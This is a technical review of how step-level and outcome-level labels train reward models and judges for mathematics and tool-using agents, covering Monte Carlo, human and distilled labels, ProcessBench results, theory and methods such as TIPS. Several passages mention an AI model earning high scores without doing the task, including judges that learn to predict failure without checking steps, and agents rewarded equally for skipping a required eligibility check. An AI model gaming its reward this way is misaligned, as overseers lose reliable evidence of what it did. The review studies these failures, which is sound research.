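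Monte Carlo labels can make a PRM too strict or too lenient. On OlympiadBench, another of the four sets, the PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions. A PRM trained on a stronger model's labels for the same solutions accepted 97.1%. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 93.8% but located only 7.4% of the errors.

The ranking changes when the PRM only has to choose an answer. The team's own Monte Carlo labels rank first on that test and human labels third, although the differences are small and no PRM in the table beats majority voting, which scores 66.2%. The test does not penalize a PRM for approving bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. This helps explain why automatic labels looked better than human ones in *Math-Shepherd*, which compared the labels by how well the resulting PRMs chose answers.

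### Labels from a stronger model

The third row of the table shows distilled labels, which a stronger model supplies for training a weaker one. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model read each solution and judge directly whether each step was correct. This takes one reading per solution instead of dozens of continuations.

The smaller model can learn the labeller's mistakes as well as its skill. The 72-billion-parameter labeller scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to find errors and took a majority vote over eight attempts. The smaller model trained on its labels scored 46.5.

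The two automatic methods work better together. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the stronger model's labels marked the error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest did as well as one trained on the full dataset with the stronger model's labels. Their 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way, scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels.

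Selecting training examples carefully also helps without a second labeller. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) reports that a PRM trained on 40,000 examples, chosen by a measure of uncertainty, outperformed PRMs trained on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labelled ones.

### Judges that reason before scoring a step

Most of these PRMs are classifiers that score a step without explaining the score. The StepWiser judge instead receives the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes an analysis, and then marks the step positive or negative. Xiong and colleagues train it by GRPO with a reward of 1 when its mark matches the Monte Carlo label. The judge can provide process supervision for the solver, but is itself trained by outcome supervision, because its reward depends only on the mark and not on the analysis.

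With the labels that gave the best result, the 7-billion-parameter StepWiser judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same kind of labels. The judge's written reasoning explains only part of the improvement. In a version that scored 60.5, removing the reasoning but keeping reinforcement learning reduced the score to 47.9. Training without balancing positive and negative examples also reduced it to 47.9, because the judge learned to approve steps too often.

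The judge also gained more than the classifier from labels that reflect how a step changes the chance of success. Switching from the ordinary hard labels to the best of these raised the judge's score from 53.8 to 61.9, but raised the classifier's only from 38.9 to 39.7. Noisy labels seem to do less damage when the model can check the mathematics itself.

### How the sources compare now

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) published a more recent comparison of ProcessBench scores in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, which tests a way to learn step marks from verdicts alone. The table shows some of the other models they list. The first six rows after the heading are PRMs trained by other groups or reproduced from their methods.

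| Source of the step labels | Model | Size (parameters) | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Qwen2.5-Math, *Math-Shepherd* data | 7 billion | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo | SCAN | 4 billion | 61.7 |
| Human | Qwen2.5-Math, PRM800K data | 7 billion | 56.5 |
| Human and distilled | ThinkPRM | 14 billion | 59.1 |
| Distilled | UniversalPRM | 7 billion | 74.3 |
| Monte Carlo and distilled | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | 78.3 |
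| None (prompted only) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | 63.8 |
| None (prompted only) | Claude 4.7 Opus | not given | 79.3 |
| None (prompted only) | GPT-5.4-Instruct | not given | 79.4 |
| None (prompted only) | o1-mini | not given | 87.9 |

These scores can't be used to rank the label sources, because the models and data also differ. The 72-billion-parameter PRM leads the one trained on human labels by almost 22 points, but even the 7-billion-parameter version of the same design leads it by 17. *Uncertainty-Based Methods* reports that this smaller version was trained on 1.8 million examples, compared with 264,000 for the PRM trained on human labels. Human labels might do as well at that scale, but none of these comparisons included that many.

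The prompted models are a more serious challenge to step-label training. Two general-purpose models scored about 79 without any training as PRMs, slightly above the best PRM in the table. OpenAI's o1-mini had already reached 87.9 in the original ProcessBench paper in 2024. Even the prompted 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than SCAN, which trained the same model on Monte Carlo labels. A developer with access to a strong reasoning model may not need a separate labelling project to find errors in written mathematics. But running such a model on every step of every rollout still costs money, and researchers need human labels to measure its accuracy.

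### Why interactive tasks raise the cost

Monte Carlo labelling requires going back to a step and trying again from there. In mathematics, developers can do this by giving the model the same text again. But an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may already have sent an email or deleted a file. Unless the developers can restore the earlier state, they cannot sample eight continuations from it. A judge inspecting a live computer may likewise get only one attempt.

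Even where developers can reset the environment, success may be too rare to produce useful labels. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter model's attempts at long interactive tasks, and 96.5% failed. Yet human annotators and a leading language model found useful signals, such as a valid operation or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts. If continuations by the same model also nearly always failed, Monte Carlo labels would give most of these actions a zero.

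*TRCA* uses a cheaper substitute, a checklist for each type of task. A language model writes each checklist before training, so no judge model has to run during it. The items cover finding relevant evidence, completing a required operation and making an invalid move.

A human reader may also be unable to score an action when it happens. Whether a search was useful can depend on whether the agent later uses what it found. Some failures have no bad step to mark. Fan, Cong and colleagues point out that an agent may do nothing clearly invalid and still fail because it omitted an action or gathered too little evidence. Attempt D at the Acme claim failed this way when it stopped before looking up Alder.

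### Labelling the steps of agents

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a human-labelled test set for such tasks. It contains attempts by five models at each of 200 tasks, including multi-step questions, web research and customer service. These 1,000 trajectories have 8,509 steps in total.

A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable exploration that makes little difference, such as following a valid link to a page that fails to load. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or starts on an unrelated part of the task.

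Two people labelled every trajectory independently, and each had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. They agreed on 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767.

The annotators saw official solutions and labels proposed by three language models, because a pilot had shown that the more complex tasks were too ambiguous without this help. To check whether the proposals had swayed them, a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing any model's labels, and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proposals mostly made the task easier. The five-point drop could also mean that the proposals had some influence on the labels, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

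Models are less reliable labellers here than people. The best of 20 models matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps and located the first error (or correctly found none) in 65.8% of trajectories. The models tended to approve too many steps, and the two examined in detail had the most trouble with neutral steps.

The dataset also shows how omissions distort a step count. Of the five agents, the one that succeeded least often still had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making more mistakes.

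### When even experts differ

Interactive work in a specialist field is even harder to label. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, asked AI coding agents to convert data from eight neuroscience papers into a common format. Many of the decisions, such as which recordings to exclude, have several defensible answers, and a subtle mistake can ruin the dataset without causing a visible failure. In one run, an agent divided time too coarsely and lost much of the detail in the neural activity, yet its dataset scored better than the human reference on the final test.

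Two human evaluators each rated the same 1,236 decisions on a five-level scale from "incorrect" to "better" than the reference. Their ratings correlated at 0.607. When the scale was reduced to acceptable or not, they agreed 90% of the time, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance because most decisions were acceptable. Of the 159 decisions that the first evaluator rejected, the second rejected only 95. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.55, lower than the 0.767 in *AgentProcessBench*, although the two studies used different scales.

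Zhang and Branson then had AI agents do the rating. Without a reference solution, the agents' ratings correlated at only about 0.25 with the human ratings. With a reference solution and notes explaining its decisions, the correlation rose to about 0.50. One of the two agents caught 137 of the 159 rejected decisions with this help, up from 89 without it, but it also rejected 332 that the first evaluator had accepted. Both agents often penalized a solution for superficial differences from the reference. Using one company's model to rate another's work did not help.

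Once a reference solution exists, an agent can rate many attempts against it at little cost. But to write the reference solution, a scientist who knows the field must study the paper, convert the data by hand and document every decision. This work limited the study to eight datasets.

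## How much can a judge learn about steps from verdicts alone?

When the answer is known, a verdict label takes almost no effort to produce, while a dependable step label may take several expert readings. Researchers have therefore asked how much a judge could learn about steps from verdicts alone. The results from statistical theory are encouraging, but they depend on conditions that language models often fail to meet. In experiments, the best results come from judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

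### Working out step rewards from totals

A shopper whose receipts list the items but only the total paid can, with enough receipts, work out the price of each item. Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie apply the same idea to training data in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They start from n recorded trajectories of T steps each, with a total reward R for each trajectory and no rewards for single steps. The learner has a set F of candidate reward functions, each of which gives a reward to every action in every state. It picks the candidate whose sums best match the recorded totals:

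$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in F} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) - R_i \Big)^2$$

The learner fits this function on half of the data and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half. Any offline training algorithm that needs step rewards can then run on the second half.

Training changes the model's behaviour. The fitted rewards match the totals of trajectories that the old policy produced, but they also need to be accurate for the new policy. Coverage describes how well the old data represent what the new policy will do. One measure of coverage is the largest ratio, across whole trajectories, of a trajectory's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Another is the largest such ratio for a single action in a single state.

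The two ratios can be very different. Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and the state records only how many steps have passed. The old policy chooses at random and the new one always takes the first action. The new policy's only trajectory has probability 1 under the new policy and 1/1,024 under the old one, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024. Each action in it has probability 1 under the new policy and 1/2 under the old one, so the ratio for each action is 2. With thirty steps, the trajectory ratio exceeds a billion, while the ratio for each action is still 2.

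The main theorem needs only the ratio for single actions, written C here. If F contains the true reward function, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where J(π) is the new policy's true expected reward, Ĵ(π) is its expected reward according to the fitted function, |F| is the number of candidates, and ≲ hides a constant. To keep the error below ε, it is enough for n to be of the order of T³C log(|F|/δ)/ε². Doubling the number of steps multiplies this amount by eight if C stays the same. A bound based on whole trajectories would have grown by a factor of 1,024 when the example went from ten steps to twenty.

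When rewards are fitted to totals, errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might be too high for some steps and too low for others, and the new policy might then favour the overrated steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that this cannot cause much harm in states that the old policy visits often. They assume that what follows a state depends only on the state, not on the path that led there, so any beginning that reaches a state can be combined with any ending that starts from it. If the error in the beginnings varied a lot, the endings could not always cancel it, and some totals would be wrong. Accurate totals therefore require the error of each part to be nearly constant at every frequently visited state. The new policy reaches the other states at most C times as often as the old one did, so they remain rare. The error from changing policy therefore adds up over the steps instead of multiplying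 along the trajectory.

Learning from true step rewards also requires coverage, and in the worst case it takes at least about C/ε² trajectories. Outcome supervision therefore increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in T. The authors conclude that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. A polynomial factor can still be large, since T³ is 8,000 for twenty steps, although this is an upper limit and the actual factor may be smaller.

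The theorem does not guarantee that a judge can point out the false step, because the fitted function can be wrong about individual steps and still correctly predict how well each policy performs. For example, adding 0.2 to the reward of every first step and subtracting 0.2 from every last step leaves all the totals unchanged.

### Why advantages make better step rewards

The same paper examines the common shortcut of estimating Q, the average return after a given action, and using it as the step reward. The soft Monte Carlo labels in *Math-Shepherd* are such estimates. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that Q can mislead training even when the estimates are perfect, but that the advantage function of any policy is a sound step reward.

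A made-up two-step task shows why. A judge first opens either a summary or the full record, then reads it and gives a verdict. If it opens the summary, it is right 60% of the time, no matter how carefully it reads. If it opens the full record, it is right when it reads carefully and wrong when it doesn't, and it currently reads the record carefully only 10% of the time. It opens each document half the time, so it is right 35% of the time overall.

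| Plan | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the summary, give a verdict | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 60% |
| Open the full record, read carefully | 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 | −0.25 + 0.90 = 0.65 | 100% |

Training on Q would favour the summary, because the sum counts its good prospects twice. The advantages add up to each plan's improvement over the current judge, so they rank the plans correctly. In general, for a current policy μ and a new policy π,

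$$J(\pi) = J(\mu) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Since J(μ) is fixed, the policy with the largest expected sum of advantages also has the largest true reward. But in one constructed task, the policy with the largest expected sum of Q values falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the reward scale.

This result is consistent with what Xiong and colleagues found: their judge learned more from labels that reflected a change in the success rate. But advantages still measure progress towards the right verdict, so a false step such as "Mira was born in Lyon" can have a positive advantage. Estimating advantages by Monte Carlo also still takes a lot of computation, because it requires new rollouts from individual steps.

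### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee disappears if the data never contain a step that the new policy takes. If no recorded judge ever looked up Alder, C is infinite for a policy that does. Adding verdict labels or step labels to the same trajectories cannot help, because none of them includes the lookup. This matters most in interactive tasks, where the judge's own actions determine what the data contain.

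A language model's state normally includes everything it has written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out that the ratio for single actions then becomes essentially the ratio for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length. The theorem therefore helps a text-writing judge only if different wordings with the same meaning can count as one state.

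A developer can also treat a verdict reward as a sum of step rewards by giving zero to every step except the last. The theorem then holds, but the true step rewards contain no information about the earlier steps.

The theorem covers only recorded data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that collects its own data. They again find that outcome rewards are almost as good as step rewards if a suitable measure of coverage is bounded. But they also construct a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown quantities, where learning takes roughly d² trajectories with step rewards and a number exponential in d with outcome rewards. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because a poor fit may keep the learner away from the data that would correct it. Their general algorithm fits rewards and values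 together, but they describe the optimization this requires as computationally inefficient.

A small data requirement therefore does not guarantee that a practical algorithm exists. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem, in which a learner sees either all the intermediate steps of a generated sequence or only its end. There may be no efficient algorithm that can learn from as little data as the paper's bounds allow. None of these results shows that GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, will find the solution even when the data are sufficient.

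*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), however, shows that outcomes can reveal little about early steps when each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to evaluate a step grows exponentially with its distance from the end. In one of Emadi's examples, a million outcomes are enough to evaluate steps up to about 110 from the end when η is 0.9, but only about 32 when η is 0.7. Sampling more rollouts from the same starting point helps only to a limited extent. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them give no more information than ten independent ones. Emadi explains that his result does not contradict the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, because coverage in his setting worsens exponentially with length.

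Emadi's learner sees every step but has to infer from outcomes whether a step was valid, whereas a language model can often tell from the text. For example, it can read "Alder is in Germany" next to a passage that places Alder in France and notice the conflict. Training on verdicts may then only need to make the model use an ability it already has.

### Step scores from models trained on outcomes

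Two methods from 2024 derived step scores from outcome labels without asking the judge to write any analysis. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an outcome reward model with a particular form, known as ImplicitPRM. Its score for a solution y is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π_θ(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability given by a fixed reference model, and β is a scale factor. The logarithm splits into one term per token, so adding the terms for a step's tokens gives a score for that step.

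Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to a step lies between the average and the maximum outcome score over continuations from that point. Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate that average, and hard labels estimate the maximum. ImplicitPRM therefore avoids sampling continuations, but it too estimates a solution's prospects instead of checking its steps. In selecting among sampled answers to MATH problems, it outperformed the team's own version of *Math-Shepherd* with less than 1/38 of the training data. Further training on step labels did not improve its performance on that test.

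In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer will be right. They then look for sudden drops in its confidence. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.72 and then to 0.30, the relative changes are −10% and −58%. With their threshold of −50%, the method marks the step where the second drop occurs as wrong, along with every later step. They train a new verifier on these marks. In a test on arithmetic errors, where the two sides of an equation did not match, this threshold gave a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90, but such errors are unusually easy to detect.

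ImplicitPRM and AutoPSV both did poorly when Fan, Cong and colleagues tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step. After training on 197,000 trajectories with outcome labels, ImplicitPRM scored 41.5 and AutoPSV 45.3. The underlying 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 when simply prompted to examine the solution. ImplicitPRM was still slightly better than majority voting at choosing one of eight answers (68.8% against 67.8%), so a score can help rank solutions without showing where they go wrong.

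### Rewarding only the verdict

Fan, Cong and colleagues propose a different method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS). The judge reads a problem and a candidate solution, writes a chain of thought, marks each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. During training, it receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and its step marks are not checked.

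In one of their examples, a solution claims that 0 raised to a very large power equals 1, because any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. A judge that examines this step can see that the solver has swapped the base and the exponent, and will predict that the answer is wrong. A judge that skims the solution may accept it. Suppose six of eight rollouts reject the answer and two accept it. TIPS uses a form of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so each rejection gets an advantage of +0.25 and each acceptance gets −0.75. Every token in a rollout, including those in the thought and the step marks, shares that rollout's advantage. Careful checking therefore becomes more likely if it leads to correct verdicts more often than skimming does.

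*RL Tango* (2025) had already used a similar reward for a verifier that also judged individual steps. It rewarded the verifier for its final judgment and for correct formatting, and used the step judgments to train a solver.

### How much the thought must contain

Fan, Cong and colleagues support TIPS with a bound from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a known result has none. The derivation uses five quantities:

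- X is what the model has computed from the problem and the solution before it starts to write;
- Z is the thought it writes;
- Y is the set of true step labels;
- D is the true outcome, right or wrong;
- P is the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong.

H(D|X) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once X is known. I(Z;D|X) is the amount by which the thought reduces that uncertainty:

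$$I(Z;D \mid X) = H(D \mid X) - H(D \mid X,Z)$$

The judge derives its verdict from X and Z, so the two together leave no more uncertainty about the outcome than the verdict does on its own. Once the verdict is known, the only open question is whether it is wrong. That uncertainty is at most h(P), where

$$h(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

This gives the first half of the bound:

$$I(Z;D \mid X) \ge H(D \mid X) - h(P)$$

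The second half connects the outcome to the steps. There are two equivalent ways to count the information in the thought about steps and outcome together, depending on which comes first:

$$I(Z;Y \mid X) + I(Z;D \mid Y,X) = I(Z;D \mid X) + I(Z;Y \mid D,X)$$

The last term cannot be negative. The second term on the left cannot exceed H(D|Y,X), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even when every true step label is known. Therefore

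$$I(Z;Y \mid X) \ge H(D \mid X) - h(P) - H(D \mid Y,X)$$

The information about step correctness in the thought is at least the difficulty of the verification minus both a term for the judge's errors and the uncertainty that the steps leave about the outcome.

In an invented case with one bit of difficulty, the judge can predict the outcome no better than chance before it starts to write. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, h(P) is about 0.47. When the steps almost determine the outcome, leaving a residual uncertainty of 0.05 bits, the thought must contain at least 0.48 bits of information about the steps. If the residual uncertainty is 0.5 bits, this minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

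Even 0.48 bits does not guarantee correct step labels. If one of ten steps is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, finding it takes about 3.3 bits. A thought can satisfy the bound without locating the error, because revealing that some step is wrong gives information about the steps by ruling out the possibility that all of them are valid. The judge could also find the error in its thought and then mark a different step, since the reward does not depend on the marks. The bound explains why verdict training might encourage a judge to check steps, but only experiments can show whether its labels are accurate.

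### Results on mathematics

Fan, Cong and colleagues trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on 3,200 trajectories with outcome labels, and the improvement on ProcessBench was large. The "Instruct" version answers directly by default, while the "Thinking" version is built to reason at length before answering.

| Method | Base model | Outcome-labelled trajectories | ProcessBench |
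|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM | Instruct | 3,200 | 26.7 |
| ImplicitPRM | Instruct | 197,000 | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV | Instruct | 3,200 | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV | Instruct | 197,000 | 45.3 |
| Prompted only | Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| TIPS | Instruct | 3,200 | 77.7 |
| Prompted only | Thinking | none | 60.3 |
| TIPS | Thinking | 3,200 | 85.2 |

The score of 85.2 is higher than that of any model trained on step labels in the same comparison. Training on verdicts added about 25 points, but the model could already find many mathematical errors when prompted.

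The judge's improvement did not come simply from getting better at solving problems. Training the Instruct model to judge with TIPS raised its ProcessBench score to 77.7 but left its accuracy on the 2026 AIME competition at 53.3%. When the team instead trained the Instruct model as a solver, with rewards for correct final answers, its AIME accuracy rose to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench score fell slightly, to 62.8.

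Training helped the Instruct model much less when it output its labels without writing out its reasoning first. Its ProcessBench score rose by only 0.7 points, from 47.5, compared with 13.9 points for the version that reasoned first, and its verdicts became 5.6 points less accurate. But the outputs without reasoning averaged 48 tokens and hardly varied between rollouts, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout gets the same reward. The result could reflect this lack of variety as well as the lack of reasoning.

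Two doctoral-level annotators also checked the Instruct judge's feedback on 60 solutions. The judge located the first error correctly in 47 cases and explained it correctly in 38 of those, so both the location and the explanation were correct in 63% of cases.

TIPS made much less difference to choosing answers. The Thinking model picked a correct solution from eight candidates 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% afterwards.

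### Results on agents

The gains were smaller and less even on *AgentProcessBench*, the human-labelled test of agents that use tools. The table shows how often each judge located the first error, or correctly found none, before and after TIPS. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, GAIA tests general assistants on tasks such as web research, BFCL tests function calls, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service.

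| Base model | HotPotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.2 → 58.0 | 35.6 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 35.6 | 42.4 → 48.4 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.4 → 61.2 | 33.6 → 41.2 | 37.2 → 43.6 | 43.6 → 50.4 | 43.7 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 56.8 → 53.6 | 31.6 → 48.8 | 30.8 → 32.4 | 46.8 → 49.2 | 41.5 → 46.0 |

Every model's average rose, but the 8-billion-parameter model got worse on HotPotQA. If the test's 1,000 trajectories are evenly divided among the four sets, that 3.2-point fall is eight trajectories and the 0.8-point gains are two each. The 17.2-point rise on GAIA is much harder to attribute to chance. The training data came from the same four sources, with close matches to the test questions removed, so the results do not show how well the skill transfers to unfamiliar kinds of task.

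Fan, Cong and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. In mathematics, judging the final answer usually means checking the derivation. But an agent can take only valid steps and still fail because it missed an action or relied on thin evidence, as in attempt D at the Acme claim. In the bound, this means H(D|Y,X) is large, so a judge can learn to predict failure without learning much about which steps are valid.

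This explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure the residual uncertainty for either kind of task. Agent trajectories differ from mathematical solutions in other ways, such as the tools involved and what counts as a correct step. The explanation also does not account for the fall on HotPotQA, where the two smaller models improved slightly.

### When verdicts improve and step labels get worse

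A judge's skill at giving verdicts and its skill at finding wrong steps do not always improve together. When TIPS trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, the model's verdicts improved quickly, but its score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, rose at first and then fell as training continued. A version of the same model that had previously learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning improved at both tasks and then levelled off.

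Fan, Cong and colleagues suspect that the weaker model learned to recognize solutions that were likely to be wrong, while its checks of individual steps remained incomplete or poorly grounded. The reward could not discourage this, and a developer who watched only verdict accuracy would not have noticed it.

The team suggests stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the judge's responses start getting shorter. This rule needs no step labels and limited the damage in their experiments. A small set of human step labels would be a more direct safeguard and would cost far less than labelling a whole training set.

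### Looking for the weakest link

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents another recent method, whose scoring rule is based on the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. The model gives each prefix (the solution up to step t) a probability p_t that it already contains an error. The only training label is whether the final answer was right, so the method has to combine these probabilities into one prediction.

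Taking the largest probability would follow the principle most literally, but it failed in practice. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model learned to judge that one and gave the earlier prefixes a meaningless score. It had turned into an ordinary outcome reward model. The team instead uses a weighted average that gives more weight to prefixes with a higher probability of error:

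$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp(p_t/\alpha)}$$

The prediction is close to the largest probability when α is small and moves toward the plain average as α grows. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the prediction is about 0.87 when α is 0.2 and 0.52 when α is 1. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the early ones always affect the prediction.

With α set to 1, this method scored 37.6 on ProcessBench with a 3-billion-parameter model and 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one. ImplicitPRM scored 30.9 and 32.5 with the same models and training data. The team chose α based on scores on one of the four parts of ProcessBench, so a few human step labels influenced the result. Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method trails models trained on human step labels. It also scores far below TIPS, but TIPS began with much stronger models. When prompted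 to find errors, the 7-billion-parameter model used here scored 19.9, while the two starting models for TIPS scored at least 60.

A further experiment suggests that unreliable outcome labels cause part of the gap. When a solution reaches the right answer through a false step, its label wrongly implies that every step was valid, which breaks the weakest-link principle. The team therefore took human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and gave each a single label for whether any of its steps was wrong. With α at 0.2, a model trained on these labels came close to one trained on every step label. A model can thus learn a good deal about where errors lie from one label per solution, but somebody has to check the steps to produce that label, which isn't necessary when solutions are labelled by comparison with a known final answer.

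## What does each kind of supervision fail to catch?

Outcome labels can miss an agent's faulty actions, as well as false steps in a solution, because a faulty action may not change the final reply. Outcome supervision does not discourage such faults if only the reply is scored. Process supervision can penalize them, but it needs a scorer for the steps, and the model may learn to earn high scores without doing the task.

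### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much a judge misses when it reads only a customer's request and an agent's final reply. The agent works at a simulated refund desk, where a written procedure requires it to identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the authorized amount or escalate the case, and then reply. The software doesn't enforce this procedure, so it will refund an order whose eligibility the agent never checked, as a real payments system would.

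The 400 trajectories consist of 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. A script that always follows the procedure produced the clean runs. To make each faulty run, a second program changed one step in a copy of a clean run and replayed it, so that later tool outputs were consistent with the change. The labels are exact because Mohammadi inserted every fault, and each faulty run has a clean original for comparison.

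The originals matter because the share of faults a judge flags can mislead. A judge that flags every run finds every fault without telling good work from bad. Paired discrimination corrects for this by comparing the judge's verdicts on each faulty run and its original:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_i^{0})\big)$$

where τ_i is a faulty run, τ_i⁰ is its original, n is the number of pairs, and f is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it does not. A perfect judge scores +1, and a judge that cannot tell the two apart scores 0. The main results use 251 pairs, because the judges did not see the originals of the other 49 faults.

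Mohammadi used the same 14-billion-parameter model as two judges. The reply-only judge read the request and the reply and decided whether the agent had resolved the case. It flagged 61% of the faults but also 33% of the clean runs, for a paired discrimination of +0.163. The step-checking judge read the whole trajectory and had to compare each step with the procedure. It flagged 86% of the faults and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of +0.829.

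The table gives the share of each fault that the two judges flagged, with paired discrimination in brackets. The final result is the refund or escalation, not the wording of the reply.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Final result still correct? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | yes | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
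| Requests the policy for an invented product code | no | yes | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | in half the cases | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | no | no | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | yes | no | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

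Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge receives the same text for the faulty run and the original and cannot tell them apart. Its flag rate of up to 76% on these faults reflects only how often it flags clean replies in similar cases. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, despite instructions not to treat unseen steps as evidence of a failure. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly escalated an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order. Faults that can occur only when a refund is due therefore seemed easier to detect. When Mohammadi reran the judge on newer serving software, its flag rates on these faults fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

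The study tests judges and does not train them, but it implies that if a developer used the reply-only verdict as a reward, an agent would on average receive as much reward for skipping the eligibility check as for making it. A program that compared the final refund or escalation with the correct one would measure the outcome better, but it would catch only the 125 faults that change the refund or escalation and miss the other 175.

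Programmed rules can check steps in place of a language model. Eight such rules caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on clean runs, but they missed all the repeated look-ups and invented promises. Another rule, which required the exact order of steps, caught every repeated look-up. It also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated a case more than once.

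An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same step-checking instructions flagged 99% of the faults, the best rate of any judge tested, but it also flagged every clean run. Its paired discrimination was −0.012, so its verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones. The clean originals are necessary to detect this failure. The judge still named the planted step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged.

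### What the judge sees and what it has to check

The two 14-billion-parameter judges differed in both what they read and what they had to do. Mohammadi separated these effects by testing all four combinations of input and task, using 141 clean runs so that every faulty run was paired with its original.

| What the judge read | Its task | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
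|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

No instruction helps a judge find a fault that is absent from its input. Once the judge can see the steps, the instruction matters mainly for less conspicuous faults. When told to judge only the reply, the model still flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated look-ups.

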